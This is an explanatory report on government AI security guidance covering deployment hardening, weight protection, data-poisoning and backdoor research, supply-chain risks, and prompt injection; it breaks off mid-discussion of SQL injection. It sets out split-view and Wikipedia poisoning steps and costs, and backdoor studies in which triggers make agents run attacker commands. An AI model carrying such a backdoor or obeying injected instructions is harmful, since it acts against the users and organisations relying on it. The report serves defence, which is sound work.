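*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide mainly for users of AI systems, followed in January 2024. The Australian Signals Directorate led the work, with agencies from ten other countries. CISA lists the threats the guide covers, only some of which involve an attacker: data poisoning, manipulated inputs, false statements by generative AI, risks to privacy and intellectual property, theft of models and training data, and the re-identification of people in anonymised data.

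The NSA's AI Security Center wrote the third document, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was the centre's first release, and its main audience was owners of national security systems and defence contractors, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The advice is for organisations that install an outside developer's system on their own premises or in a private cloud. It expressly excludes those using AI that someone else runs, so the January document is a better starting point for a firm whose staff use a chatbot in a browser.

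### Secure by design

The 2023 guidelines rest on a principle called secure by design, under which the maker of a product takes responsibility for its customers' security, is open about flaws, and has senior management lead the effort. CISA and its partners first published the principle for software companies in April 2023. In October they added recommendations for makers of AI systems and models (CISA, 2023).

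The NCSC and its partners hold providers responsible for security because users seldom know enough about a model, or see enough of it, to judge its risks. A bank that rents a model, for example, can't inspect the data used to train it. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell customers about the risk and how to use the product safely. Providers should also make the safest setting the default, ask users to opt in to riskier features, and supply good audit logs at no extra charge.

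The NCSC and its partners concede that all this takes "significant resources". A supplier that skips the work can charge less, and the guidelines give no one the power to stop it.

### The 2023 guidelines, stage by stage

The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. The table lists some of the more concrete recommendations. The right-hand column is partly inferred, because the agencies don't link every recommendation to an attack.

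| Stage | Recommendation | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Scan imported models and run them in isolation | Model files that carry hidden code |
| Design | Restrict the actions a model can trigger | Prompt injection |
| Design | Reveal no more detail in outputs than users need | Evasion and model extraction |
| Development | Hold suppliers to the organisation's own security standards | Tampering before delivery |
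| Development | Record the sources of training data, including user feedback | Data poisoning |
| Development | Treat logs as sensitive data | Theft of what users typed |
| Deployment | Publish a fingerprint or signature of each model file as soon as training ends | Someone altering or swapping the file |
| Deployment | Put controls on the interface that takes queries | Extraction of the model or its training data |
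| Operation | Measure outputs over time | Tampering, and also data drift |
| Operation | Log inputs and look for hostile ones | Evasion and prompt injection |
| Operation | Treat major changes to data, models or prompts as new versions | Faults or backdoors that arrive with an update |

The agencies want developers to treat imported model files as untrusted code if the file format can store instructions along with the model's numbers. The program that loads such a file carries out the instructions, so an attacker who publishes a useful model in such a format can take over the computer of anyone who opens it, before they even use the model.

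Records of training data help after a poisoning attack, though they don't prevent one. If a bank learns that one batch of payment data was corrupt, it can use the records to find which models were trained on that batch and retrain only those.

Checking inputs is difficult because an attacker can exploit how the system processes an input before the model receives it. The guidelines mention cropping and resizing. An image can turn into a different picture when the software shrinks it for the model, so a person who checks the original upload would see nothing wrong.

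The agencies want developers to first ask whether AI suits the task. They add that a simpler model may be easier to interpret than a large one. This advice is easy to follow early on and much harder to follow later.

### Installing a bought-in model

To see how the 2024 advice applies, suppose a state unemployment office buys a language model that summarises claims for its caseworkers. The supplier took an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further on the office's past claims. The office runs the model on its own servers because the claims contain wages and medical notes. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists data privacy, lower costs and greater control as the attractions of open-weight models, and warns that many organisations aren't addressing the risks.

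The NSA and its partners tell buyers to require a threat model from the AI system's main developer, and to consider security when they draw up the contract. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how, and what they would gain. The office can insist on one much more easily before it pays. Without one, it may defend its servers well but never learn that the supplier's maintenance account can change the AI model, or that claimants' letters go into it unchecked. The agencies also want the person responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity to be responsible for the AI system's.

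To harden the environment, the office should run the model in an isolated container or virtual machine and set its firewall to allow only connections on an approved list. It should also patch the software for its graphics chips, encrypt stored data, and use login methods that resist phishing. The agencies recommend a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that an intruder may already be inside and so checks each request. Without these measures, a thief who knew nothing about AI could use one caseworker's password to reach the model and the claims behind it.

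The agencies say the office should open a new model in a separate, secure development zone before running it in the working network. There, the office should confirm the file's origin with a digital signature, scan it for malicious code, and attack it as an adversary would. Outside experts should also test the finished system. If the office skips the check, code hidden in the file could run on the same network as the claims database.

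A model that passes these checks still carries some risk. Checking the signature can't reveal poisoned training data. A scanner that looks for code can't find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger), because the backdoor is in the model's weights. The agencies recommend AI-specific scanners only "if and when available". Adversarial testing might find a backdoor, but only if the testers happened to try the trigger.

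The agencies recommend securing the application programming interface (API) through which other programs reach the model. The office should make each program identify itself, limit what it may request, encrypt the traffic and check all input. Otherwise any compromised machine on the network could query a model trained on thousands of claims. The agencies also recommend cleaning inputs to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This helps less than the other measures, because a claimant's letter arrives by a permitted route and a language model cannot reliably distinguish the office's instructions from instructions in the letter.

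**Protect the weights.** The agencies call the weights the "essence" of an AI system, since they embody the computing power, data and engineering that went into training it. They recommend

- letting only a few people reach the weights, with two-person control so that nobody can act alone;
- encrypting the stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys;
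- putting the storage in its own restricted zone, and switching off hardware connections that it doesn't need;
- returning only the minimum data through APIs, so that attackers can learn less about the model and its training data from its answers.

This applies to the unemployment office even though anyone can download the model its supplier started from, because the supplier trained the office's copy on real claims, which the model may have partly memorised. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by CISA's Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring, suggests restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. By that rule, the office should guard the weights as it guards the claim files. It should also control who can change the weights, since a dishonest administrator might find it more profitable to alter the model than to steal it.

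Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can copy them then. One possible remedy is to release the weights only to hardware that can prove its identity. OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence in place of real chips, so the office can't rely on it yet.

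**Logging.** The NSA and its partners want records of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts. Rapid or repetitive queries deserve attention because somebody may be probing the model to learn how it responds. An office that records its outgoing traffic should also notice theft of the weights, because a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If an office without logs discovered that the model had been giving bad summaries, it would have no way to find the affected claims.

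Before switching to a new version of the model, the office should fully test its accuracy, performance and security. It should also keep backups that nobody can alter, so that it can quickly return to the last version known to be good. Without the tests, a new version might start leaving seasonal jobs out of its summaries, and the office might only find out from a run of appeals. Without a clean backup, the office would have to keep using a suspect model or stop using the model altogether. Even a backup doesn't help much if the fault was there from the start, because restoring the old version would also restore the fault.

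### The objection that this is ordinary IT security

Reviewers noticed that much of this advice would suit any important computer system. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) describes the 2023 guidelines as "common sense suggestions" that mostly repeat long-held precepts. It calls them "the barest of outlines" for technology managers, but still useful. In the trade magazine Professional Security, Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys said the 2024 advice continued a trend of "doubling down on existing secure software development processes".

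The NSA and its partners end the 2024 document with eight particularly important measures, such as hardening the environment, enforcing access controls and keeping good logs. Seven of the eight would also make sense for ordinary software, such as a payroll program. The exception is the advice on model weights, which has no real counterpart there.

CISA had already set out its position in August 2023, before any of the three documents appeared. Lai and Spring write that AI is software that does "fancy data processing", and that its engineers have too often avoided the practices other software engineers follow. They argue that weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker can change a model's answer by crafting a deceptive input, but also by breaking into the server, which attackers already know how to do.

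This is a good argument about where to start, but it applies less well to attackers who can't access the server. A claimant who hides instructions in a letter needs only the office's upload page. A supplier's poisoned data also gets past the buyer's firewall, because the buyer installs the model.

Lai and Spring accept that some problems will remain after the ordinary work is done. They compare deceptive inputs to a familiar flaw, improper input validation, and call the two conceptually similar but different in practice. A programmer can write a rule that a date of birth must be a real date in the past, but a bank needs a model to detect fraud because nobody can write a rule that separates every altered payment from every honest one.

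The same recommendation can therefore mean very different work. To validate a payroll program, a tester compares its results with the correct ones, and there is an agreed way to calculate those. A summary of a 40-page claim has no single correct version. The parts of the 2023 and 2024 advice that are specific to AI come down to these:

- consider a simpler model, or adversarial training, when choosing what to build;
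- treat training data and user feedback as things that set the system's behaviour, and check them accordingly;
- limit the detail in a model's answers;
- watch for drift, and test again when data, models or prompts change;
- protect the weights, both as valuable property and as a possible copy of private data.

It is a short list, but an experienced IT department that relied on habit would probably miss most of it.

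### What has changed by 2026

The NCSC and CISA promised to review the 2023 guidelines regularly, but most of the new advice has come in separate documents. The NSA and its partners published guidance on data security in May 2025 and on AI in operational technology (the computers that monitor or control physical equipment) in December 2025. Guidance on AI agents followed in spring 2026. The older documents remain in use. Recent supply-chain guidance from the NSA and its allies refers readers to *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, according to TechInformed. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the 2023 guidelines.

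The largest gap in the 2023 guidelines is now their coverage of agents. They make only one recommendation about models that take actions, which is to restrict what those actions can be. That is still sound, but it offers little guidance for a program that may take hundreds of steps on its own. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, a later edition of a text that both documents cite, does not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers now use that method heavily to train agents.

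The NCSC's 2026 blog post *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to get ready for a wave of fixes to flaws accumulated over decades. But the 2024 advice calls for a full evaluation before an organisation redeploys an updated model, which takes time. The unemployment office can follow both pieces of advice by handling server and model updates separately. It can patch its servers within days and change the model only after testing it.

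NIST (2026) has strengthened the case for the later steps in the office's list. In June it announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI, and it presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If that is right, buyers who put nearly all their effort into the check before installation put too little into monitoring and updating afterwards.

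Protecting weights is becoming a legal requirement for the largest developers. An Illinois statute will require them to safeguard weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. But a model's capabilities can be copied without access to its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation needs only a model's answers, so two-person control and encrypted storage don't prevent it. The 2023 and 2024 advice on monitoring queries and limiting what each answer reveals is more relevant, although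 a company that sells answers can only limit them so far.

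## Protecting data, models and other components from tampering

The 2024 advice on deployment starts when a model reaches the buyer, but by then someone may already have corrupted its training data or the file that holds the model. Two later joint documents cover those earlier steps. The NSA (2025) released *AI Data Security* on 22 May 2025, which it wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*. Agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA, have put their names to it, and several issued it themselves in March 2026. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), came out on 6 March.

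### Three risks and ten practices

The NSA and its partners group the risks to data under three headings. "Data supply chain" covers data that an organisation gets from others, which may be wrong or corrupt when it arrives. "Maliciously modified data" covers deliberate poisoning, along with some unintentional faults, such as missing labels, unrepresentative samples and duplicate records. The third, "data drift", involves no attacker. The headings overlap, since a poisoned data set from the web falls under both of the first two.

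The agencies recommend ten practices.

| Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Prefer authoritative sources; log where data came from and how it changed, in a signed record that nobody can rewrite |
| Check integrity | Compare hashes (short fingerprints of the data) after storage and transfer |
| Sign data | Sign the original, and have whoever revises it sign the revision |
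| Use trusted infrastructure | Check every request, and process sensitive data in isolated "secure enclaves" |
| Classify data and control access | Sort data by sensitivity, and normally treat a model's output as being as sensitive as its input |
| Encrypt | Protect data in storage, in transit and during processing |
| Store securely | Use devices whose encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-3 |
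| Use privacy techniques | Mask personal details, add noise, or train on data that stays where it is |
| Delete securely | Wipe drives before reusing or discarding them |
| Reassess risk | Repeat the assessment as threats change |

About half of these practices mainly keep data secret and would apply equally to non-AI data such as payroll records. Only hashes, signatures and provenance records are meant to reveal tampering.

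### What hashes, signatures and provenance records can detect

SHA-256, a common hashing method, computes a 256-bit value, called a hash, from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has the original hash can compute the hash of their own copy and reject the copy if the two don't match.

The original hash has to come from somewhere the intruder can't reach. An intruder who controls a supplier's download page can replace both the file and the hash posted beside it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The supplier uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces the file can't produce a valid signature for the new one without the secret key.

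A provenance record applies the same idea to a file's whole history. Each entry states who changed what and usually contains a hash of the previous entry, so rewriting an old entry invalidates all the later ones. The NSA and its partners want the record to include even routine edits, such as a new entry for each image a developer permanently crops or flips. The developer should also check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

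Suppose the state unemployment office signs files containing 50,000 past claims and sends them to its supplier to train the summarising model. If one of the supplier's employees then alters 300 claims, the signatures will no longer match, and the log should show whose account made the change. But if claimants lied in 300 claims when they filed them, every hash and signature will still match, because nobody has changed the claims since. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that these methods check data only against its source and miss any changes made before publication.

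Signatures also depend on the signer's honesty. If an employee has a valid key and a plausible reason to edit claims, they can sign a poisoned revision. The signing record will help investigators afterwards, but it won't keep the poisoned data out of the training run.

### Buying a way into a training set

To poison a model, an attacker has to get bad examples into its training data. Researchers long assumed this was possible and studied the consequences. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker would do it.

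Many large image data sets contain no images. To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. This leaves an opening:

1. The maintainers visit a website, record the address and caption of each image, and publish the list.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain name, and the registration lapses.
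3. An attacker buys the name and gains control of every address on the list that belongs to it.
4. The attacker puts altered images at those addresses.
5. A company downloads the data set and trains a model on the altered images, with the original captions.

This is called split-view poisoning because the maintainers and the company see different content at the same address. It can work from the day a data set is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and by its release in August 2022, about 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

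Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of either COYO-700M or LAION-400M, another large set of captioned images. That is about 75,000 images in the first and 41,000 in the second. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller set of celebrity faces from 2014. (For $1,000, their text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% across ten data sets, while their table has somewhat lower figures.)

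Buying the images doesn't guarantee a working attack, because the attacker can't change the captions and needs some that suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose images with useful captions from domains they could have bought for $1,000, replaced those images in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained an image model on the result. By altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, they made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. They succeeded more than 90% of the time in making a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe.

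The NSA and its partners repeat the prices of $60 and $1,000, which show that poisoning is cheap, but leave out the share of the data each amount could poison. They don't mention that $60 was enough to poison 0.01% of the images, or that this was far more than the attack needed.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching two data sets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, however, states that "joint reporting on AI data security" has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. If this refers to *AI Data Security*, by the NSA and its partners, as it seems to, the claim goes further than its source. *AI Data Security* calls the methods viable threats and says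 in general terms that malicious actors use poisoning, but it doesn't describe an incident.

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a hash of every image along with its address, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. Six of the data sets that Carlini and colleagues studied now include hashes. The check gives complete protection against later swaps, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a data set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest. A developer who discarded every mismatch would lose about 62% of the images still available. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes them.

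### Wikipedia and the open web

An attacker who knows when a web page will be copied can poison training data without owning the page. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and AI developers train on these instead of the live site. Copying the English edition takes most of a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order. A vandal can edit an article shortly before its turn, and the bad version stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it an hour later. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as bans on the attacker's accounts. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

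The NSA and its partners advise Wikipedia to randomise the order in which articles are copied, or to hold back each snapshot until editors have reviewed it. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism and copying in random order takes 24 hours, a randomly timed edit has roughly a 2.5/24 chance of being copied, so about 90% of articles would be safe. This assumes the vandal doesn't keep vandalising the same article. Neither measure helps against an edit too subtle for editors to notice.

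Most text for language models comes from general crawls of the web, which have no editors and no trusted original to compare against. The agencies suggest accepting a claim or caption only if it appears on many different sites. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. This may be sensible for an unemployment office, but large developers are unlikely to follow it. An attacker also may not need their own website. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed that poisoned text can enter training data through public discussion areas on other people's pages. They also introduced a method for estimating how much of it survives crawling and filtering, which earlier work had mostly ignored.

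### How many documents a backdoor needs

A backdoor is harder to notice than poisoning that just makes a model worse, because it stays hidden until its trigger appears. NIST classes it as an attack on integrity. Researchers used to express how much poisoned data an attack needed as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models were safer, since 0.1% of a huge data set is more text than most attackers could plant.

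In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models got proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

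The researchers measured the backdoor's success by comparing how unpredictable the model's writing was with and without the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but was unreliable with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it.

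The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

These results undercut advice from the NSA and its partners five months earlier, which suggested adding clean training data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool, gives further reason to doubt this advice. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples,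 regardless of their share of the data. Clean examples also helped hide the backdoor by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. More clean data may still dilute ordinary errors, but I wouldn't count on it against a deliberate backdoor.

The figure of 250 documents has been applied more broadly than the evidence supports. Producing gibberish is about the simplest hidden behaviour there is, and Anthropic's account of the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they kept training on clean data alone, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen page into the training data, since someone who could guarantee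 the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since filled part of this gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned some of the text so that a trigger would make the model run a command of the attacker's choosing. They then used three stages of training on clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor survived all three. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking string in the user's request. The figure fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in other material.

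That 0.1% amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So a few thousand documents can plant a dangerous behaviour in an agent, but so far one that rarely appears. However, the attack worked better on larger models, and even a 1.4% rate would be a serious concern for a company whose agents handle millions of tasks.

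Some evidence also suggests that clean training can help. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training and saw almost no effect. One plausible reason is that the preference data concerned harmful requests, as the deactivated backdoor did, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor involved typing commands. If so, a developer can train away harmful behavior that resembles something in the clean data, but can't rely on this training to remove behavior that nobody has thought of.

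### Telling drift from an attack

The NSA and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be poisoning.

The speed of a change does not reliably show whether drift or tampering caused it. The agencies' examples of drift include a data supplier switching a measurement from miles to kilometres. If a bank's fraud model had learned from payments made an average of 12 miles from home, the average in its incoming data would jump to 19.3 overnight, with no attacker involved. A patient fraudster could make the model decline slowly from one retraining to the next by getting a few fraudulent payments a week recorded as legitimate. A backdoor may not affect average accuracy until somebody uses the trigger.

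The rule is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate first than for determining what happened. The agencies' more detailed advice, which is better, is to monitor inputs as well as outputs and to compare new data statistically with the training data. This would show the bank that one field had changed while the rest had not. In health care, the agencies want continuous monitoring so that staff catch drift before it affects patients.

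The usual fix for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, which is also the data that an attacker has had the best chance to influence. The agencies recommend cleaning the data before every round of training, including small updates. If a bank retrains its model automatically each month but cleaned its data only when it built the first model, a fraudster has a new chance every month to corrupt the model with tampered data.

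### The six components of the supply chain

Organisations obtain more than data from others. TechInformed noted that the joint supply chain guidance covers six components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre provides questions about them that buyers can ask vendors.

| Component | What can go wrong | What to ask | Some remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Errors, poisoning, or leaks through the model | Where does it come from, and how do you know that nobody has tampered with it? | Quarantine and test outside data |
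| Models | Code hidden in the file, or a backdoor in the weights | How do you verify that a saved model is sound? | Safer file formats; tests of every version |
| Software | Flawed or counterfeit libraries | How do you check the components you depend on? | Scanning, patching, an inventory |
| Infrastructure | New communication protocols that complicate firewalls | How do you limit what an attacker can reach? | Separate networks for administration |
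| Hardware | Weak drivers or firmware for AI chips | The same | Signed drivers and firmware |
| Third-party services | A breach at the provider, or confusion over who is responsible | How do you guard against a provider's poor security? | Assessments, contract terms, monitoring |

Familiar supply chain attacks are most likely to occur in software. In 2024 an attacker tampered with a published AI library so that people who installed it also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Attackers may also publish a malicious library under a name that differs by one letter from a popular one, so that developers who mistype the name install it. These attacks are not specific to AI, but AI projects tend to depend on many libraries, which gives attackers more opportunities.

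Both groups of agencies suggest using ensembles to spot corrupt data or models. Developers train several models on different data and compare their answers. A model that has learned from poisoned data should disagree with the others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the cost may rule this out for lower-risk uses. Ensembles of large language models have a further weakness, because their developers draw on much of the same web text. If 250 documents can affect a model of any size, the same documents might affect every model in the ensemble.

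### Why opening a model file can run hidden code

The 2023 guidelines told developers to treat some imported model files as untrusted code because of how programs save models. A model in memory is a structure of linked objects, including layers, settings and large blocks of numbers. To save it, a program has to "serialise" it, or flatten it into a single sequence of bytes from which another program can rebuild it.

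Some file formats store a model as instructions for rebuilding it. Python's pickle format, which AI developers have used for years, holds instructions such as "call this function with these values and keep the result", and the loading program follows them in order. Nothing in the format limits these instructions to harmless functions, so an attacker can add one that runs a system command. The model may still load and work normally, so the victim has little reason to suspect the file.

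Safer formats store only data. A file in the safetensors format, for example, contains a table of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The user's own software contains the code for the layers, so the loader only copies the numbers into place and runs no instructions from the file. For older formats, some loaders have a "weights only" setting that limits them to little more than this.

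The Australian Cyber Security Centre finds that such methods rarely have significant downsides and recommends them wherever possible. They probably offer the most protection for the least effort of any measure in either document, since they remove a whole class of attack and the buyer needs no cooperation beyond a file in the right format. Scanning is less dependable. According to the centre, research from 2025 found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them.

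A safe format protects only the loading of a model. Attackers can still put code in an installation script or data-preparation program that comes with the model. They can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, which antivirus software seldom scans, although the pieces do nothing until another program assembles them. Compressing or fine-tuning the model may break up the hidden pieces, but this often makes the model perform somewhat worse. A safe format also does not remove a backdoor from the weights.

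### A bill of materials for AI

When researchers announce that a data set or library is unsafe, every organisation has to work out whether it uses it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines such a bill as a nested inventory of the elements that make up software. It is nested because components have components of their own. In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, produced with agencies from many other countries, updated the general list of what a bill should contain.

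An AI system needs additional entries. Agencies from the G7 countries, with the European Commission, agreed on a list in May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) arranges it in seven clusters: the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, data sets, infrastructure, security properties and performance measures. For the unemployment office's summariser, the bill would include

- who wrote the bill, when and with what tool, together with their digital signature;
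- the system's components, and how data flows between them and to any outside service;
- the name, version and producer of each model, with a hash of its weights;
- the model's lineage, which in this case means the open-weight model that the supplier started from;
- the model's intended use and known weaknesses;
- whether anyone uses the data that staff enter to improve the model.

Lineage is the entry most likely to be missing from an ordinary software inventory. Suppose somebody finds a backdoor in the open-weight model a year after the office bought its system. The supplier trained the model further, so the office's copy has a different name and hash, and searching for the original's hash would find nothing. If the bill of materials named the parent model, the office would learn within minutes that it may have a problem.

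The bill contains only what its author knows and chooses to report. The G7 group tells authors to write "unknown" when a producer gives no version number. That is honest, but a bill full of unknowns won't help the office much. The signature proves who wrote the bill and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true. The G7 list is also voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts it with parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) says the agencies will probably revise the list as the technology changes.

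### What a buyer can do without seeing the training data

Much of the advice on poisoning assumes access to the training data. An organisation that rents or downloads a trained model usually lacks that access, so it can't check the data for anomalies, remove duplicates or compare image hashes before training. It can use this advice mainly to decide what to ask the supplier.

The unemployment office, as the buyer, does control some data. It supplies the past claims and may later send back its caseworkers' corrections. It can sign these files, log changes, and remove claims it knows to be fraudulent. These steps deserve more effort than they usually get, because fine-tuning sets are small enough to inspect and the experiments suggest an attacker would need hundreds of poisoned examples. Several hundred near-identical letters among 50,000 claims should stand out to anyone who looks for them.

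The office can also insist on a safe file format, and follow the 2024 advice on checking signatures and opening new files in isolation. It should test the model on claims the supplier has never seen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends repeating such tests throughout the model's life, and warns that they are worthless if somebody has tampered with the test data. These tests will catch a model that has become generally worse, but will probably miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and the poisoned models never ran the hidden command on a set of ordinary test prompts.

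Everything else depends on the supplier. Drawing on both documents, a buyer could reasonably ask:

- Where did the training data come from, and which earlier models does this one build on?
- How did you filter the data, and what test results show that the filter works?
- Will you certify that you know of no compromised data in the training set?
- Will you report breaches and newly found flaws to us, and how soon?
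- Will you train on our data, and in which country will you store it?
- May we, or an auditor, check your answers?

The certificate is the weakest of these, though the NSA and its partners urge buyers to "strongly consider" requiring one. It covers only *known* compromised data, so a supplier that has never looked for any can sign it in good faith. Evidence about filtering is more useful, but the agencies call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it. A promise to report breaches is easier to enforce, because the buyer can later check whether the supplier kept it.

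Buyers also differ in what they can demand. A defence ministry may get audit rights from a large AI laboratory, but a regional water company almost certainly won't. A small supplier may be willing to answer a buyer's questions but unable to, because it downloaded its base model and knows no more than the public about how the model was trained. The NSA and its partners advise caution before using a model without assurances about its data. Applied strictly, that advice would probably rule out many open-weight models, which an office may have chosen so that it could keep its claimants' records on its own systems.

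Since neither party can show that a model has no backdoor, the buyer should limit what a backdoor could do. For agents, Hu and colleagues similarly recommend least privilege, isolation and checks on risky actions before they run. The unemployment office can do this more easily than most buyers because its model only has to read a claim and return a summary, so the office can run it without internet access or the ability to execute commands. A hidden instruction to fetch and run an attacker's program would then produce only an odd line of text in a summary. A trigger that made the model leave out a claimant's wages would still work, and only a caseworker who opened the original claim would notice.

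## Prompt injection and language models inside other software

Prompt injection is easier than poisoning a model, because the attacker only has to get some text in front of the finished model and doesn't need to reach its training data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text, for example to make a bank's chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the text in something the model reads for somebody else. The indirect kind is usually more dangerous, because a stranger who fools an employee's assistant gains the use of the employee's access. A customer who fools the bank's chatbot gains little if the bank has limited it to that customer's own account.

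Britain's NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, warns that many security professionals mistake prompt injection for a new version of SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers have known how to prevent for years. He considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be prevented in a similar way.

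### How programmers cured SQL injection

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the unemployment office's website lets claimants check the status of a claim by typing in its number. A careless programmer writes the start of a command, "find the claim whose number is", and has the program add whatever the visitor typed to the end. An attacker types a number followed by more SQL, which widens the search to every claim. The database carries out the whole command because nothing in the text marks where the programmer's part ends and the visitor's begins.

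A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program sends the command with a blank where the number should go, and the database works out what the command will do before the visitor's text is filled in. The database then treats that text only as a value to compare with claim numbers, so an attacker's extra SQL is just a claim number that matches nothing. The programmer doesn't need to recognise or predict attacks.

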